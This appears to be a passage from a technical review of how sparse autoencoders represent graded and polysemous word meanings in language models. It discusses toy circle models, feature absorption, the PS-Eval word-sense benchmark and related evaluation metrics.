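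For "tie", the search returned directions near words for clothing ("trousers", "blouse"), sports seasons ("league", "championship"), match results ("scoreline", "goalless"), cables ("wires", "electrical") and opera singers ("soprano", "baritone"). The opera direction is a mistake, and the last one or two directions the method returns are often wrong. The two sports directions arguably belong to a single sense, so one sense can take up two directions. A direction can also cover several neighbouring senses. Arora and colleagues consider 2,000 directions too coarse to stand for dictionary senses, since WordNet lists far more.

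The averaging step doesn't require the senses to be separate. If a word's uses form a chain in which each resembles the next, we can cut the chain anywhere and average each part, and the average for the whole word will still be the weighted sum of the two. We therefore can't use the formula to determine whether a word has two senses or a continuous range. Its weights measure how common each sense is, not how well a particular use fits. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, adds that the sum describes a word form across a whole corpus and doesn't identify the sense of any one occurrence. A transformer's vectors for single occurrences need not follow the formula.

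Arora and colleagues also have a method for representing a single use of a word. They calculate a probability for each of the word's directions, based on its weight in the word's vector and its fit with the surrounding text. For "space" in "the space between the planets", the probabilities might be 0.6 for a direction about astronomy and 0.4 for one about gaps. They then average the directions, weighted by these probabilities. On about 2,000 pairs of words in context, similarities calculated this way had a rank correlation of 0.652 with the reference scores, compared with 0.573 and 0.622 for two kinds of ordinary word vector, which ignore context. The gain is modest, but it came from a small group of directions with graded weights, which is one way SAE features might match a graded meaning.

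### Directions and points

A weight of 0.6 might mean that a use fits a sense fairly well, or that the sense probably applies. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) points out the same ambiguity in features that are directions. A higher strength could mean that more of a concept is present, or that the network is more confident that the concept is present.

They also show that a network can use a smooth scale as a set of categories. Suppose a later layer takes a feature's strength x and computes x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7. The first number is the largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. If the network acts only on which number is largest, it treats the feature's strength as low, medium or high. A strength that varies smoothly with a word's meaning is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses the meaning in a graded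 way.

Codebook features avoid the problem because each one is either on or off, with no degrees of strength. At chosen places in the network, Tamkin and colleagues replace each activation with a sum of k vectors from a learned list, the codebook. They choose the k vectors closest in direction to the activation and add each at its full length. They then train the language model further so that it can work under this restriction, whereas an SAE leaves the model unchanged. They call the result features-as-points, in contrast with the usual features-as-directions.

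Tamkin and colleagues share the worry that such features can't represent graded properties, such as sentiment, but suggest that a network could activate several codebook vectors together, spread them over nearby words, or use different vectors for different levels. This is right in principle, since separate vectors for "mildly positive", "positive" and "very positive" would give three levels. But a smooth scale then becomes a series of steps, and a researcher has to discover that the vectors belong to the same scale.

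They also argue that their models still predict text well. A 410-million-parameter model with eight active codebook vectors in each attention head predicted 46.7% of tokens correctly on Wikipedia text, compared with 50.5% for the same model without a codebook. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters achieved 46.8%, so the restriction reduced accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by more than half. With 64 active vectors per head, the codebook model's accuracy rose to 48.4%. These figures cover every kind of prediction, so we can't tell from them whether the codebook models lost graded distinctions.

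Bhalla and colleagues analyse another version of features as points, in which each feature is a location in activation space and the strengths must add up to 1. The SAE can therefore only rebuild activations that lie between its points. This would suit a word's range of meanings if activations contained nothing else. A use of the word one third of the way from one point to another would get a strength of 2/3 for the first point and 1/3 for the second.

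But activations carry several kinds of information at once. Suppose an activation is the sum of a vector for the meaning of "space" and a vector for the formality of the text. A point near that activation stands for a combination, such as outer space in a formal text. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if the two kinds of vector lie in perpendicular subspaces, every point lies some distance from the set of meaning vectors. That distance is at least the length of the shortest formality vector, minus the error with which the points cover the data. No selection of points would therefore show the meanings of "space" by themselves. Features that are directions avoid this problem because their contributions add up, so a researcher can keep the ones that concern meaning and drop the others.

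### Features on a circle

A simple toy model places a word's uses on a circle of radius 1 in activation space, with similar uses close together. Real words probably don't form neat circles, though days of the week do. A circle is useful because we can calculate exactly how well a given number of features can represent it.

Suppose first that only one feature can be active at a time. If n features point outward at equal intervals, the worst case is a use halfway between two neighboring features, at an angle of 180°/n from each. The best strength for either feature is then cos(180°/n), which leaves a squared error of sin²(180°/n). This worst-case error shrinks as n grows.

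If two neighbouring features can be active together, four features at right angles are enough to rebuild every point exactly. A use at 30°, for example, is 0.87 along the feature at 0° plus 0.5 along the feature at 90°. More features can't reduce the error any further, but they can reduce the total strength:

| Features on the circle | Worst squared error, one active | Highest total strength, two active |
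|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.414 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 1.082 |
| 24 | 0.017 | 1.009 |

The total is highest for a use halfway between two features. With four features, such a use needs 0.707 of each, which adds up to 1.414. When the features are closer together, less of their strength cancels out sideways, so the total falls towards 1, the lowest possible value. The L1 penalty is proportional to this total, so it favours 24 narrow features over four broad ones, even though both sets rebuild the circle perfectly. A strict limit on the number of active features also favours tiling when the limit is lower than the number the shape needs.

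Trained SAEs behave much as this calculation suggests. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. In SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features, each feature became active on its own arc of the circle. Adding features kept lowering the loss slowly until the SAE had dozens of them.

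On the circle, the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, so finding eight features for eight kinds of use is weak evidence that a word has eight senses.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues extend this reasoning to manifolds of any shape. The number that matters is k, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but it needs a flat plane, so k is 2. In the notation used earlier, an SAE captures a manifold to precision ε if there is one fixed group S of at most k features such that

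‖x − Σ f_i d_i‖ ≤ ε for every x on the manifold, with the sum running over the features in S

The same few features must represent every point on the manifold. For a word, two or three features would describe its whole range of uses, and their strengths would change gradually from one use to the next.

The alternative is tiling, which Bhalla and colleagues divide into two kinds. In shattering, each feature is active on its own patch of the manifold, with little overlap. They compare this to place cells, brain cells that are each active when an animal is in a particular spot. A larger manifold needs more features, since a longer range of meanings needs more patches. For a word, the result would look like a list of senses. In dilution, several features are active on each patch and neighbouring patches share some of them, but no group of k features covers the whole manifold. The total number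 of features is often about ten times k.

The definition of capture is a little too strict for SAEs. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so two features can't span a plane. A circle centred on zero needs at least three features, or four if they are at right angles. The four-feature solution above therefore fails a strict limit of two, even though it is compact and orderly. Bhalla and colleagues also tested groups with up to two more features than the dimension, which is enough to include this solution.

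They prove that capture follows under four conditions:

- The manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions.
- The dictionary contains k features that span exactly that space.
- No two features in the dictionary overlap by more than μ, the size of the cosine of the angle between them, and μ is less than 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE rebuilds activations on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

Orthogonal matching pursuit, an idealised procedure for choosing features, then captures the manifold with an error at most proportional to λ. It adds one feature at a time, always picking the one that best matches what is left of the activation.

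The theorem shows that capture is possible, but its conditions assume much of what we want to know. The second requires that training has already found the right features. The third requires every pair of features in the dictionary to be more than 70° apart when k is 2, and more than 78° apart when k is 3. This rules out tiling, since neighbours among eight features on a circle are only 45° apart. It also rules out the four-feature solution, because two features that point in opposite directions have an overlap of 1. A trained encoder also computes all its strengths at once and may choose worse features than matching pursuit would. So we can't use the theorem to predict what ordinary training will produce.

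Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 known manifolds. They used six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments, all scaled to the same average size. They gave each one a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 active features.

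For each manifold, they picked the few features that best explained its true contribution, removed all the others, and measured how much of the contribution the SAE could still rebuild. The score was highest with about four active features. With fewer, unrelated manifolds had to share features, and with more, the SAE moved into dilution, with many redundant features active on each point. Even then, a statistical method that groups features by which ones are active together recovered the original shapes, so the geometry was evidently still there.

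The location of the peak is a little puzzling. Each manifold needs between one and four dimensions, so a sum of four takes about ten numbers to describe. An SAE with four active features provides only four, which suggests that it captured many of the shapes only approximately. Groups of features that were active together were clearest with 8 to 16 active features. The benchmark is less crowded than a language model is thought to be, because all 48 manifolds together need about 126 dimensions and the space has 128.

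The existence of a best sparsity setting is a problem for word meanings, because whoever trains an SAE chooses one setting for all words and other concepts. If the uses of "fire" vary in one way and those of "dismiss" in four, no single setting is likely to suit both.

### Tiling at the expense of rarer concepts

Tiling also uses up features that could have represented something else. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as allocating a fixed number of features among many concepts of different frequencies. If every concept is either present or absent, the best solution gives one feature to each, starting with the most common, so a larger SAE finds rarer concepts. But many features can tile a single manifold, each lowering the loss a little on every activation where the manifold appears.

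The circle gives a rough idea of the trade-off between dividing it more finely and representing a new concept. Averaged over all its points, the total strength is 1.055 with 8 features and 1.006 with 24. At a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the 16 extra features lower the average loss by about 0.0003 each. If the circle is relevant to one activation in ten, that is 0.00003 per feature across all activations. A feature for a new on-or-off concept lowers the loss by about 0.9 wherever the concept occurs, so it reduces the overall loss less than another circle feature would if the concept appears in fewer than about one in 30,000 activations. Rare senses of ordinary words could easily be less frequent than that.

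Michaud and colleagues generalize this by assuming that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with n features is proportional to n^−β. A small β means that extra features keep reducing the loss even when a manifold already has many. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts that the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size. If β is less than α, most additional features go to manifolds that are already well covered. In one simulation, where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were on or off, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

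Whether real SAEs do this is an open question. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of roughly 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. Estimating α from the rate at which language models improve with size, a method they call highly speculative, gives 0.07 to 0.34. Those numbers would put SAEs in the bad regime, but their best evidence suggests that SAEs avoid it. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs didn't tile, and the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension.

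The encoder may explain this. A ReLU feature needs a threshold to be active only on a narrow arc. With a threshold of 0.9, a feature is active within 26° of its direction for points at distance 1, within 63° at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5, so no fixed threshold gives the same narrow arc at every distance. Four features at right angles need no threshold and work equally well at all distances. This explanation would also cover JumpReLU SAEs, which behaved the same way in the experiments. It might not cover TopK, which compares features with one another and could select by angle at any distance.

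How an SAE represents word meanings therefore depends largely on whether the length of the relevant part of an activation varies from use to use. Michaud and colleagues consider such variation realistic and cite earlier work that observed it in language models. If they are right, an SAE may describe a word's range of meanings with a few broad features.

They also looked for direct signs of dense tiling in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. Features that tile a small manifold densely should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours. For the 24 features on the circle, the cosine between neighbours is 0.97. Only a small fraction of the SAE features had such close neighbours, and in the SAE they examined more closely, these near neighbours were never active in over 250 million tokens. This makes dense tiling unlikely in those SAEs, but it is little evidence on whether five or six features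 that are further apart cover a word's range.

### A feature whose strength matters

The experiments so far concern groups of features, but a single feature's strength can also carry information. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) shows this with a small transformer that copies pairs of items in order. Earlier work found that this transformer stores both items in one activation and represents their order by their relative strengths, with no separate feature for order. An SAE that recorded only which items were present would lose the order.

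In one SAE trained on these activations, a single feature tracked how much more the transformer attended to the first item than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. For 98% of the features, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling the feature up or down made the transformer swap the two items in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the feature was active. The feature's strength therefore affected the transformer's output and wasn't just a by-product of the SAE.

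This is a useful counterexample to methods that treat features as on or off, but a copying task has little in common with word meaning. The transformer has to choose between two orders, and no output falls between them. A large enough change in the feature's strength swaps the output, but that doesn't show that an intermediate strength represents an intermediate case. The feature may work like the scale with three settings that Tamkin and colleagues describe. The quantity it tracks also varies along one dimension and is known in advance, unlike the differences between uses of "space". A comparable test for a word would need graded human ratings of many uses, and would have to check that the middle of the feature's range corresponds to the middle of the ratings.

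### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, broad features tend to split into narrower ones. For example, features for algebra and geometry may replace a feature for mathematics. This feature splitting would be harmless if the narrower features only added detail. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a less orderly form of splitting, in which a broad feature stays in the dictionary but stops being active on some of the cases it should cover.

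They first produced the effect in a toy model with four concepts whose directions were at right angles to each other. One concept was present in 25% of the data points and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts occur only together with the common one, changing nothing else. The SAE now learned a feature for the common concept that was inactive whenever that rarer concept was present, and a feature for the rarer concept whose direction combined the two.

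Sparsity explains why. Suppose both concepts are present at strength 1. With separate features, two are active and their total strength is 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation exactly at a strength of 1.414, so fewer features are active and the L1 penalty is smaller. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the narrow feature has absorbed the direction of the broad one. They prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever one concept implies another in this way.

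The same thing happens in language models. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on words that start with "S" but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's cosine, but it is about five times as active and so contributes a similar amount. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

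Their experiments on language models concern spelling, but word senses can form hierarchies too. If a model represents outer space as a special case of empty space, absorption would leave the general feature active on jungle clearings and gaps between teeth but inactive on outer space. The two features would never be active together, so a researcher might conclude that "space" has two unrelated meanings, even though the narrower feature's direction would still contain the shared meaning. Erk and colleagues found that raters often consider several senses of a word to fit the same use. An SAE trained to activate fewer features may represent such a use with a feature for only one of those senses.

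Comparing the directions of the features would reveal some of these cases, but a researcher who looked only for strongly similar directions would miss "short", which has a cosine of only 0.12.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

One objection to SAEs is that they find no canonical set of features. If features were the natural units of a model's representations, SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. But *MetaSAEs* reports that one SAE has a general feature for "too", while another has separate features for excess and for "me too". It isn't clear that either set is the correct one.

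The circle shows that this instability is unavoidable for continuous concepts. If eight evenly spaced features are all rotated by 20°, each one points in a new direction and is active on a different arc, but the error and penalty in the training objective stay the same. Two SAEs could therefore describe the same uses of a word with different features and be equally correct. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this accounts for some of the instability others have reported. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found that SAEs with different individual features agreed closely on the shape of a given manifold.

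The objection has more force for differences in level, where one SAE has a broad feature and another has several narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to address this problem by arranging features in nested groups. Bhalla and colleagues trained versions with 32,768 features, in which the groups contain the first 4,096 features, the first 8,192, the first 16,384, and all of them. Training requires each group to reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest group has little room for narrow features, so its broad features need to be active on every case they cover, even when a narrower feature in a larger group describes the case in more detail. That should reduce absorption, and it lets one SAE hold both a general feature for "space" and specific ones for its uses.

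Nesting works best when narrow meanings fall under broad ones, but graded meanings often lack that structure. When the two ends of a chain of uses have little in common, there may be no general meaning for the smallest group to represent, and the larger groups can still divide the chain at arbitrary points. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs.

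## Same-sense and different-sense tests

Toy models show what an SAE can do with a range of meanings, but the meanings of real words may not form circles or spheres. A simple way to test real words is to collect pairs of sentences that share a word, label whether the word has the same meaning in both, and check whether the SAE's features agree with the labels. This test is easy to score, but it requires a yes-or-no answer for every pair, and human ratings suggest that many pairs don't have one.

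### How PS-Eval works

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados published the Word-in-Context dataset (WiC) in 2019 to test whether word vectors change with context. Each item is a pair of sentences that share a target word, and the pair is labeled "same meaning" or "different meanings". Minegishi and colleagues turned WiC into a test for SAEs called PS-Eval. They kept only target words that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, encodes as a single token. This left 1,112 pairs, 556 with each label.

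The test has four steps:

1. Put each sentence into the prompt "[sentence]. The [word] means", which gives, for example, "The space between his teeth. The space means".
2. Take the model's activation at the second mention of the word, where it can reflect the whole sentence.
3. Run the activation through the SAE and note which feature is strongest.
4. Compare the strongest features for the two sentences.

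Every pair then falls into one of four cells:

| | Same top feature | Different top features |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | True positive | False negative |
| **Different meanings** | False positive | True negative |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning, and F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the top features classify correctly. Because half the pairs have the same meaning and half have different meanings, accuracy is also the average of recall and specificity.

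The prompt suits nouns better than verbs. With the target verb "save", it becomes "The save means", which makes "save" look like a noun. A second mention also isn't quite an ordinary use of the word. The activation there contains whatever the model has carried forward from the sentence, plus anything it computes because a definition seems to be coming.

Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens, which lists the tokens a feature makes more likely, to check in some examples whether the top features concern meaning. For "space" in an example about astronauts in outer space, the tokens include "flight", "gravity" and "craft". For the space between the teeth, they include "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The token "shuttle" appears on both lists.

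The results for "ball" are less convincing. One sentence is about a dance that was emptying out before a fire alarm sounded, and its top feature favours "oons", "istics", "antine" and "park". All four tokens complete a longer word or name that begins with "ball", such as "balloons" or "ballpark", so the feature probably reflects the spelling, although Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" with social gatherings. The other sentence, about a ball rolling into a corner pocket, has a different top feature that favours "handler" and "player". PS-Eval therefore counts the pair as a success, even though the first sentence's feature seems to have nothing to do with dances.

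### Codes that ignore meaning

An SAE can score high on some of these metrics without representing meaning. Suppose each sentence's top feature is chosen at random from the 24,576 features in Minegishi and colleagues' standard SAE. Two random choices match about once in 24,576 pairs, so we would expect every pair in the test to have different top features. All 556 different-meaning pairs would then count as correct and all 556 same-meaning pairs as wrong, giving 100% specificity, 0% recall and 50% accuracy. Minegishi and colleagues discuss this case and warn against using specificity alone. They recommend accuracy or F1 as a safer single measure.

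F1 is also misleading, but in the opposite case, where every sentence has the same top feature. Recall is then 100%, specificity is 0%, and precision and accuracy are both 50%, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1/1.5, or 0.67. That score looks reasonable even though the code contains no information about meaning. F1 ignores true negatives, so it favours codes that rarely change their top feature.

These two cases are useful for judging the published scores. In the table below, the SAEs' recall and F1 scores come from Minegishi and colleagues. The SAEs' specificity and accuracy are calculated from the recall, precision and F1 scores that Minegishi and colleagues reported.

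| Code (GPT-2 small, layer 4) | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always different | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Always the same | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.67 |
| ReLU SAE | 90% | 53% | 72% | 0.76 |
| TopK SAE, k = 384 | 62% | 73% | 67% | 0.66 |
| JumpReLU SAE, learned threshold | 99.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.67 |

### Results for GPT-2 small

Most of the experiments used layer 4 of GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained their SAEs on WiC text, with 32 features per dimension. SAEs trained on general text had higher recall and lower precision, so their top features changed less often.

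ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK SAEs, even though researchers designed JumpReLU and TopK to improve the balance between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that improving this balance doesn't necessarily produce features that separate meanings.

ReLU ranks first, but the order of TopK and JumpReLU depends on the metric. The JumpReLU SAE in the table scores almost exactly the same as a code that never changes its top feature. The TopK SAE has a slightly lower F1 but classifies 67% of pairs correctly, far better than chance. At layer 6, however, the accuracy of the same kind of TopK SAE falls to about 52%, while ReLU remains ahead. The study therefore supports ReLU fairly consistently but does not establish a consistent order for the other two methods.

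These SAEs were also unusually dense. On average, 531 features were active at once in the ReLU version and between 729 and 831 in the JumpReLU versions, about as many as the activation has dimensions. A much sparser JumpReLU SAE might give different results.

Accuracy also depended on the size of the SAE:

| Features per dimension | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 60.1% | 63.3% | 65.9% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
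| Layer 6 | 49.8% | 62.0% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 66.9% |

Minegishi and colleagues report that accuracy levels off at around 64 features per dimension. This fits the layer 4 results, although accuracy there dropped by only about ten pairs between 64 and 128. At layer 6, accuracy was still rising at 128. If larger SAEs divide a word's uses more finely, recall should eventually fall, because two uses labeled as the same sense would get different top features. The accuracy figures alone can't show whether this had begun. The ReLU scores in the earlier table imply an accuracy of 72%, higher than any in this comparison, so the two comparisons probably didn't use exactly the same SAEs.

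Specificity was higher in deeper layers, improving from around layer 6. It was also higher for SAEs trained on attention output than on the residual stream or MLP output. Minegishi and colleagues infer that the model separates meanings gradually as it processes a word, and that attention contributes to this. The inference is plausible because attention is the only step that brings in information from the rest of the sentence.

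But specificity would also be higher if top features changed more often, regardless of meaning. The SAEs for attention output had a lower F1 than the others, which fits this explanation. For ReLU SAEs, recall fell from 90% at layer 4 to 81% at layer 6, while specificity rose from about 53% to 65%. Much of the gain on different-meaning pairs therefore came with a loss on same-meaning pairs. A clear improvement in telling meanings apart would raise specificity without lowering recall.

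Minegishi and colleagues also tested SAEs that other researchers had released. One for GPT-2 small reached 66% accuracy, but those for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B reached only 51% and 52%. Gemma 2 2B is a much larger and more capable model than GPT-2 small, so it is unlikely to be worse at telling word senses apart. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that researchers need to tune SAE settings separately for each model. Gemma's accuracy may also be low because the strongest feature in its SAE usually concerns something other than the word's meaning.

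### Top features and graded meaning

PS-Eval labels every pair as having either the same meaning or different meanings. It counts the jungle clearing and the gap between the teeth as the same meaning, so an SAE loses a point if their top features differ, even though someone rating the pair on a five-point scale might well choose a number in the middle. An SAE with separate features for clearings and narrow gaps might describe these uses better than one with a single feature for both, but it would score worse.

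Comparing top features is also limited because each use has only one, so the comparison always sorts a word's uses into separate groups. If uses A and B share a top feature, and B and C do too, then A and C must also share it. But when meanings are graded, people may judge that A and B have the same meaning and that B and C do, but that A and C differ. Top features can match at most two of those three judgments, whatever the features are.

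The circle from the toy models shows that comparing only top features can be misleading even when an SAE represents a range of meanings perfectly. Take four features at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. A use at 40° has strengths of 0.77 and 0.64 on the first two features, and a use at 50° has 0.64 and 0.77. These uses are only 10° apart but have different top features, while uses at 50° and 130° are 80° apart and share one. Comparing all four strengths would give the correct distance in both cases, but PS-Eval discards that information because it checks only which feature is strongest.

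Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the strongest feature doesn't always match the intended meaning and may reflect unrelated aspects of the input. This is a serious concern because hundreds of features are active at once. For instance, if one feature responded strongly to the prompt's request for a definition, it could be the top feature for every sentence, which would produce scores like those of the JumpReLU SAE. The researchers propose that future versions compare the whole distribution of features. That would also help with graded meaning if the comparison kept each feature's strength and the labels allowed for intermediate cases.

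### Cosine distance and sparsity

In a separate experiment, Minegishi and colleagues compared whole codes using cosine distance. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For pairs with different meanings, the two activations were close together and the two codes were further apart. They conclude that the SAE separates meanings that the language model distinguishes poorly.

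The larger distances could have other causes, though. Activations often have a large component in common, which makes the cosine distances between them small. Suppose two activations share a component of length 10, and each also has its own component of length 1, at right angles to the shared one and to the other activation's. Their cosine distance is about 0.01. Subtracting the shared component raises it to 1, although the difference between the activations stays the same. An SAE subtracts a learned offset before encoding, which could have some of this effect.

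Sparsity can also increase the distance. Two codes that share few active features are nearly at right angles, whatever those features represent. If each code had 531 equally strong active features chosen at random from 24,576, the two would share about 11 on average, and their cosine distance would be about 0.98. A random code would therefore score very well on this measure, as it does on specificity.

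A comparison with same-meaning pairs is missing. If their codes are as far apart as those of different-meaning pairs, the distance gives no information about meaning. A fairer test would measure how often a different-meaning pair is further apart than a same-meaning pair, in both the activations and the codes. Only the order of the distances would matter, so a general increase in distance would give the codes no advantage.

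Another experiment by Minegishi and colleagues suggests that sparsity does more than make codes less alike. They trained a dense version of the SAE, with the sparsity penalty set to zero, and tested it on PS-Eval. The sparse version had higher accuracy, precision, recall and F1, with the biggest difference in recall. If sparsity only made codes less alike, recall should have fallen. This supports the idea that sparse features group uses with the same meaning, at least for the top feature, but it doesn't show whether the distances between whole codes follow meaning.

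### Overlapping strengths

Another approach compares how strongly a feature responds to each category. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that a feature can be active on several concepts and still distinguish them if its activation strength differs enough between them. They suggest that such a feature may even count as monosemantic. By this standard, a feature that responds strongly to outer space and weakly to gaps would do well, but PS-Eval would mark it as a failure if it were the top feature for both.

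Their concept-separability score starts from the distribution of a feature's strengths for each of k concepts. It measures how far these distributions are from one another with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(M) − (1/k)[H(P₁) + … + H(P_k)]

Here, P₁ to P_k are the distributions for the separate concepts, M is their average, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The feature's score is √(JSD/log₂k), which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The score for an SAE or layer is the average of its features' scores.

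For example, suppose a feature's strength is medium on half of the outer-space uses of "space" and high on the other half. On uses that mean a gap, it is low half the time and medium half the time. Each distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. Their average is a quarter low, a half medium and a quarter high, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.5 bits, and the score is its square root, about 0.71. An on-or-off measure would show no difference between the two senses, because the feature is active on every use of both.

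Fereidouni and colleagues applied the score to broader categories than word senses. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, about 16,000 features | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, about 65,000 features | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

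The SAEs score higher everywhere, but by much less for emotions than for news topics. This could be because emotions overlap more than topics do, though Fereidouni and colleagues didn't test this.

Sparsity may inflate these scores too. Fereidouni and colleagues give a feature the maximum score of 1 whenever all its activity belongs to a single concept. A feature that is active on just one text in the dataset therefore scores 1, even if it responds to something unrelated, such as a typing error. SAEs have many features that are rarely active, while the dimensions of an ordinary activation are almost never exactly zero. Some of the gap between the first row and the others could come from this scoring rule.

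However, the score can also fall as sparsity increases. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) reported that reducing the number of active features from 116 to 55 lowered the score by 18% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, reducing the number from 48 to 15 lowered the score by 11.5%. The larger SAE also scored lower than the smaller one on SST-2, at 0.219 compared with 0.386. The 2026 version found that larger SAEs consistently score higher, but it had replaced these two datasets with parts of speech and named entities, so that finding doesn't cover SST-2, the clearest exception.

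Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept from the model while leaving the others intact. Setting the relevant features to zero worked better in SAEs than in the original activations in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Their own method reduces a feature's strength according to how likely that strength is to have come from the target concept. With this method, SAEs did better in 38 of 40 comparisons. This is evidence that a feature's strength carries information that a list of active features leaves out.

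The score suits graded meanings better than comparing top features does, because it uses how strongly features respond. But it still requires each input to belong to one category, and it penalizes any overlap. Suppose a feature responds at medium strength to "the space between the planets" and similar phrases, and a dictionary assigns half of them to outer space and half to gaps. These phrases would lower the feature's score, even though a medium response is a sensible way to represent intermediate cases. A feature that matched the dictionary's arbitrary division exactly would score higher.

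### Comparing two uses with a concept

Another design needs no threshold because it only compares how well two uses fit a concept. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tried this without an SAE. They use only the sign of each dimension of the residual stream. To define a concept such as "vehicle", they take example words and find the dimensions whose signs best distinguish those words from the rest of the vocabulary. A new word's score is the share of these dimensions that have the expected sign.

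Their test of word senses has 77 cases. Each one pairs an ambiguous word with a sentence that uses it in the concept's sense and another that uses it in a different sense. The method succeeds if the word scores higher in the first sentence. Nalagatla and colleagues could use between 40 and 70 of the cases with each of four language models, and the success rate was between 69% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. They published some examples from Qwen 3.5-4B:

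| Word | Concept | Score in the concept's sense | Score in the other sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| train | vehicle | 0.931 | 0.448 |
| owl | bird | 0.938 | 0.562 |
| pine | tree | 0.935 | 0.613 |
| date | fruit | 0.875 | 0.583 |
| seal | animal | 0.750 | 0.525 |
| calf | body part | 0.628 | 0.752 |
| copper | metal | 0.780 | 0.923 |
| whip | weapon | 0.667 | 0.889 |

Nalagatla and colleagues report that very different senses separate cleanly, and that failures are concentrated among words whose senses are both concrete and close to each other, such as body parts and metals. We would expect roughly this pattern if the model represented similarity by degree, since close senses would differ in fewer dimensions. But this explanation came after the results, and closeness here can't mean the same as relatedness in a dictionary, because the two familiar senses of "calf", part of a leg and a young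 cow, have little to do with each other. A stronger test would have people rate how close the senses are and then check whether the ratings predict the failures.

The separation was also usually smaller than in these examples. Averaged over all the cases for each model, the score was only 0.015 to 0.044 higher in the concept's sense than in the wrong sense, a difference of between one and five signs for a concept with 100 dimensions. The averages use a different choice of dimensions from the examples, which may explain part of the contrast. Several words also score fairly high in the wrong sense, such as "pine" at 0.613, perhaps because some of the dimensions follow the word form regardless of context.

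Of the 175 concepts Nalagatla and colleagues list, physics terms and countries were among the easiest to identify from single dimensions. "Sadness" was among the hardest, which they attribute to its being a matter of degree. "Bird" was in the same weak group, but the method still separated the two uses of "owl" by a wide margin. Evidently, a concept that is hard to detect in any single dimension can still be clear from many dimensions together.

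## Separating word form from meaning

A feature that is active on every use of "space" could represent a meaning that all the uses share, such as room or extent, or only the fact that the word is "space". PS-Eval can't distinguish the two because Minegishi and colleagues compared only sentences that share a word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) varied the word and the meaning separately, which allows a rough estimate of how much each contributes.

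### The two-by-two design

Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences in four conditions. With "space" in "the space between his teeth" as the first use in every pair, the second use might be:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "the space between the planks" | "astronauts in outer space" |
| **Different word** | "a gap in the fence" | "a bowl of soup" |

For each pair, they measured how similarly a model's MLP neurons respond to the two target words, mainly by cosine similarity. If the neurons represented only meaning, their response to "gap" would be as close to their response to the first "space" as that of another "space" with the same sense. Changing the sense of "space" would not affect the similarity if the neurons represented only word form.

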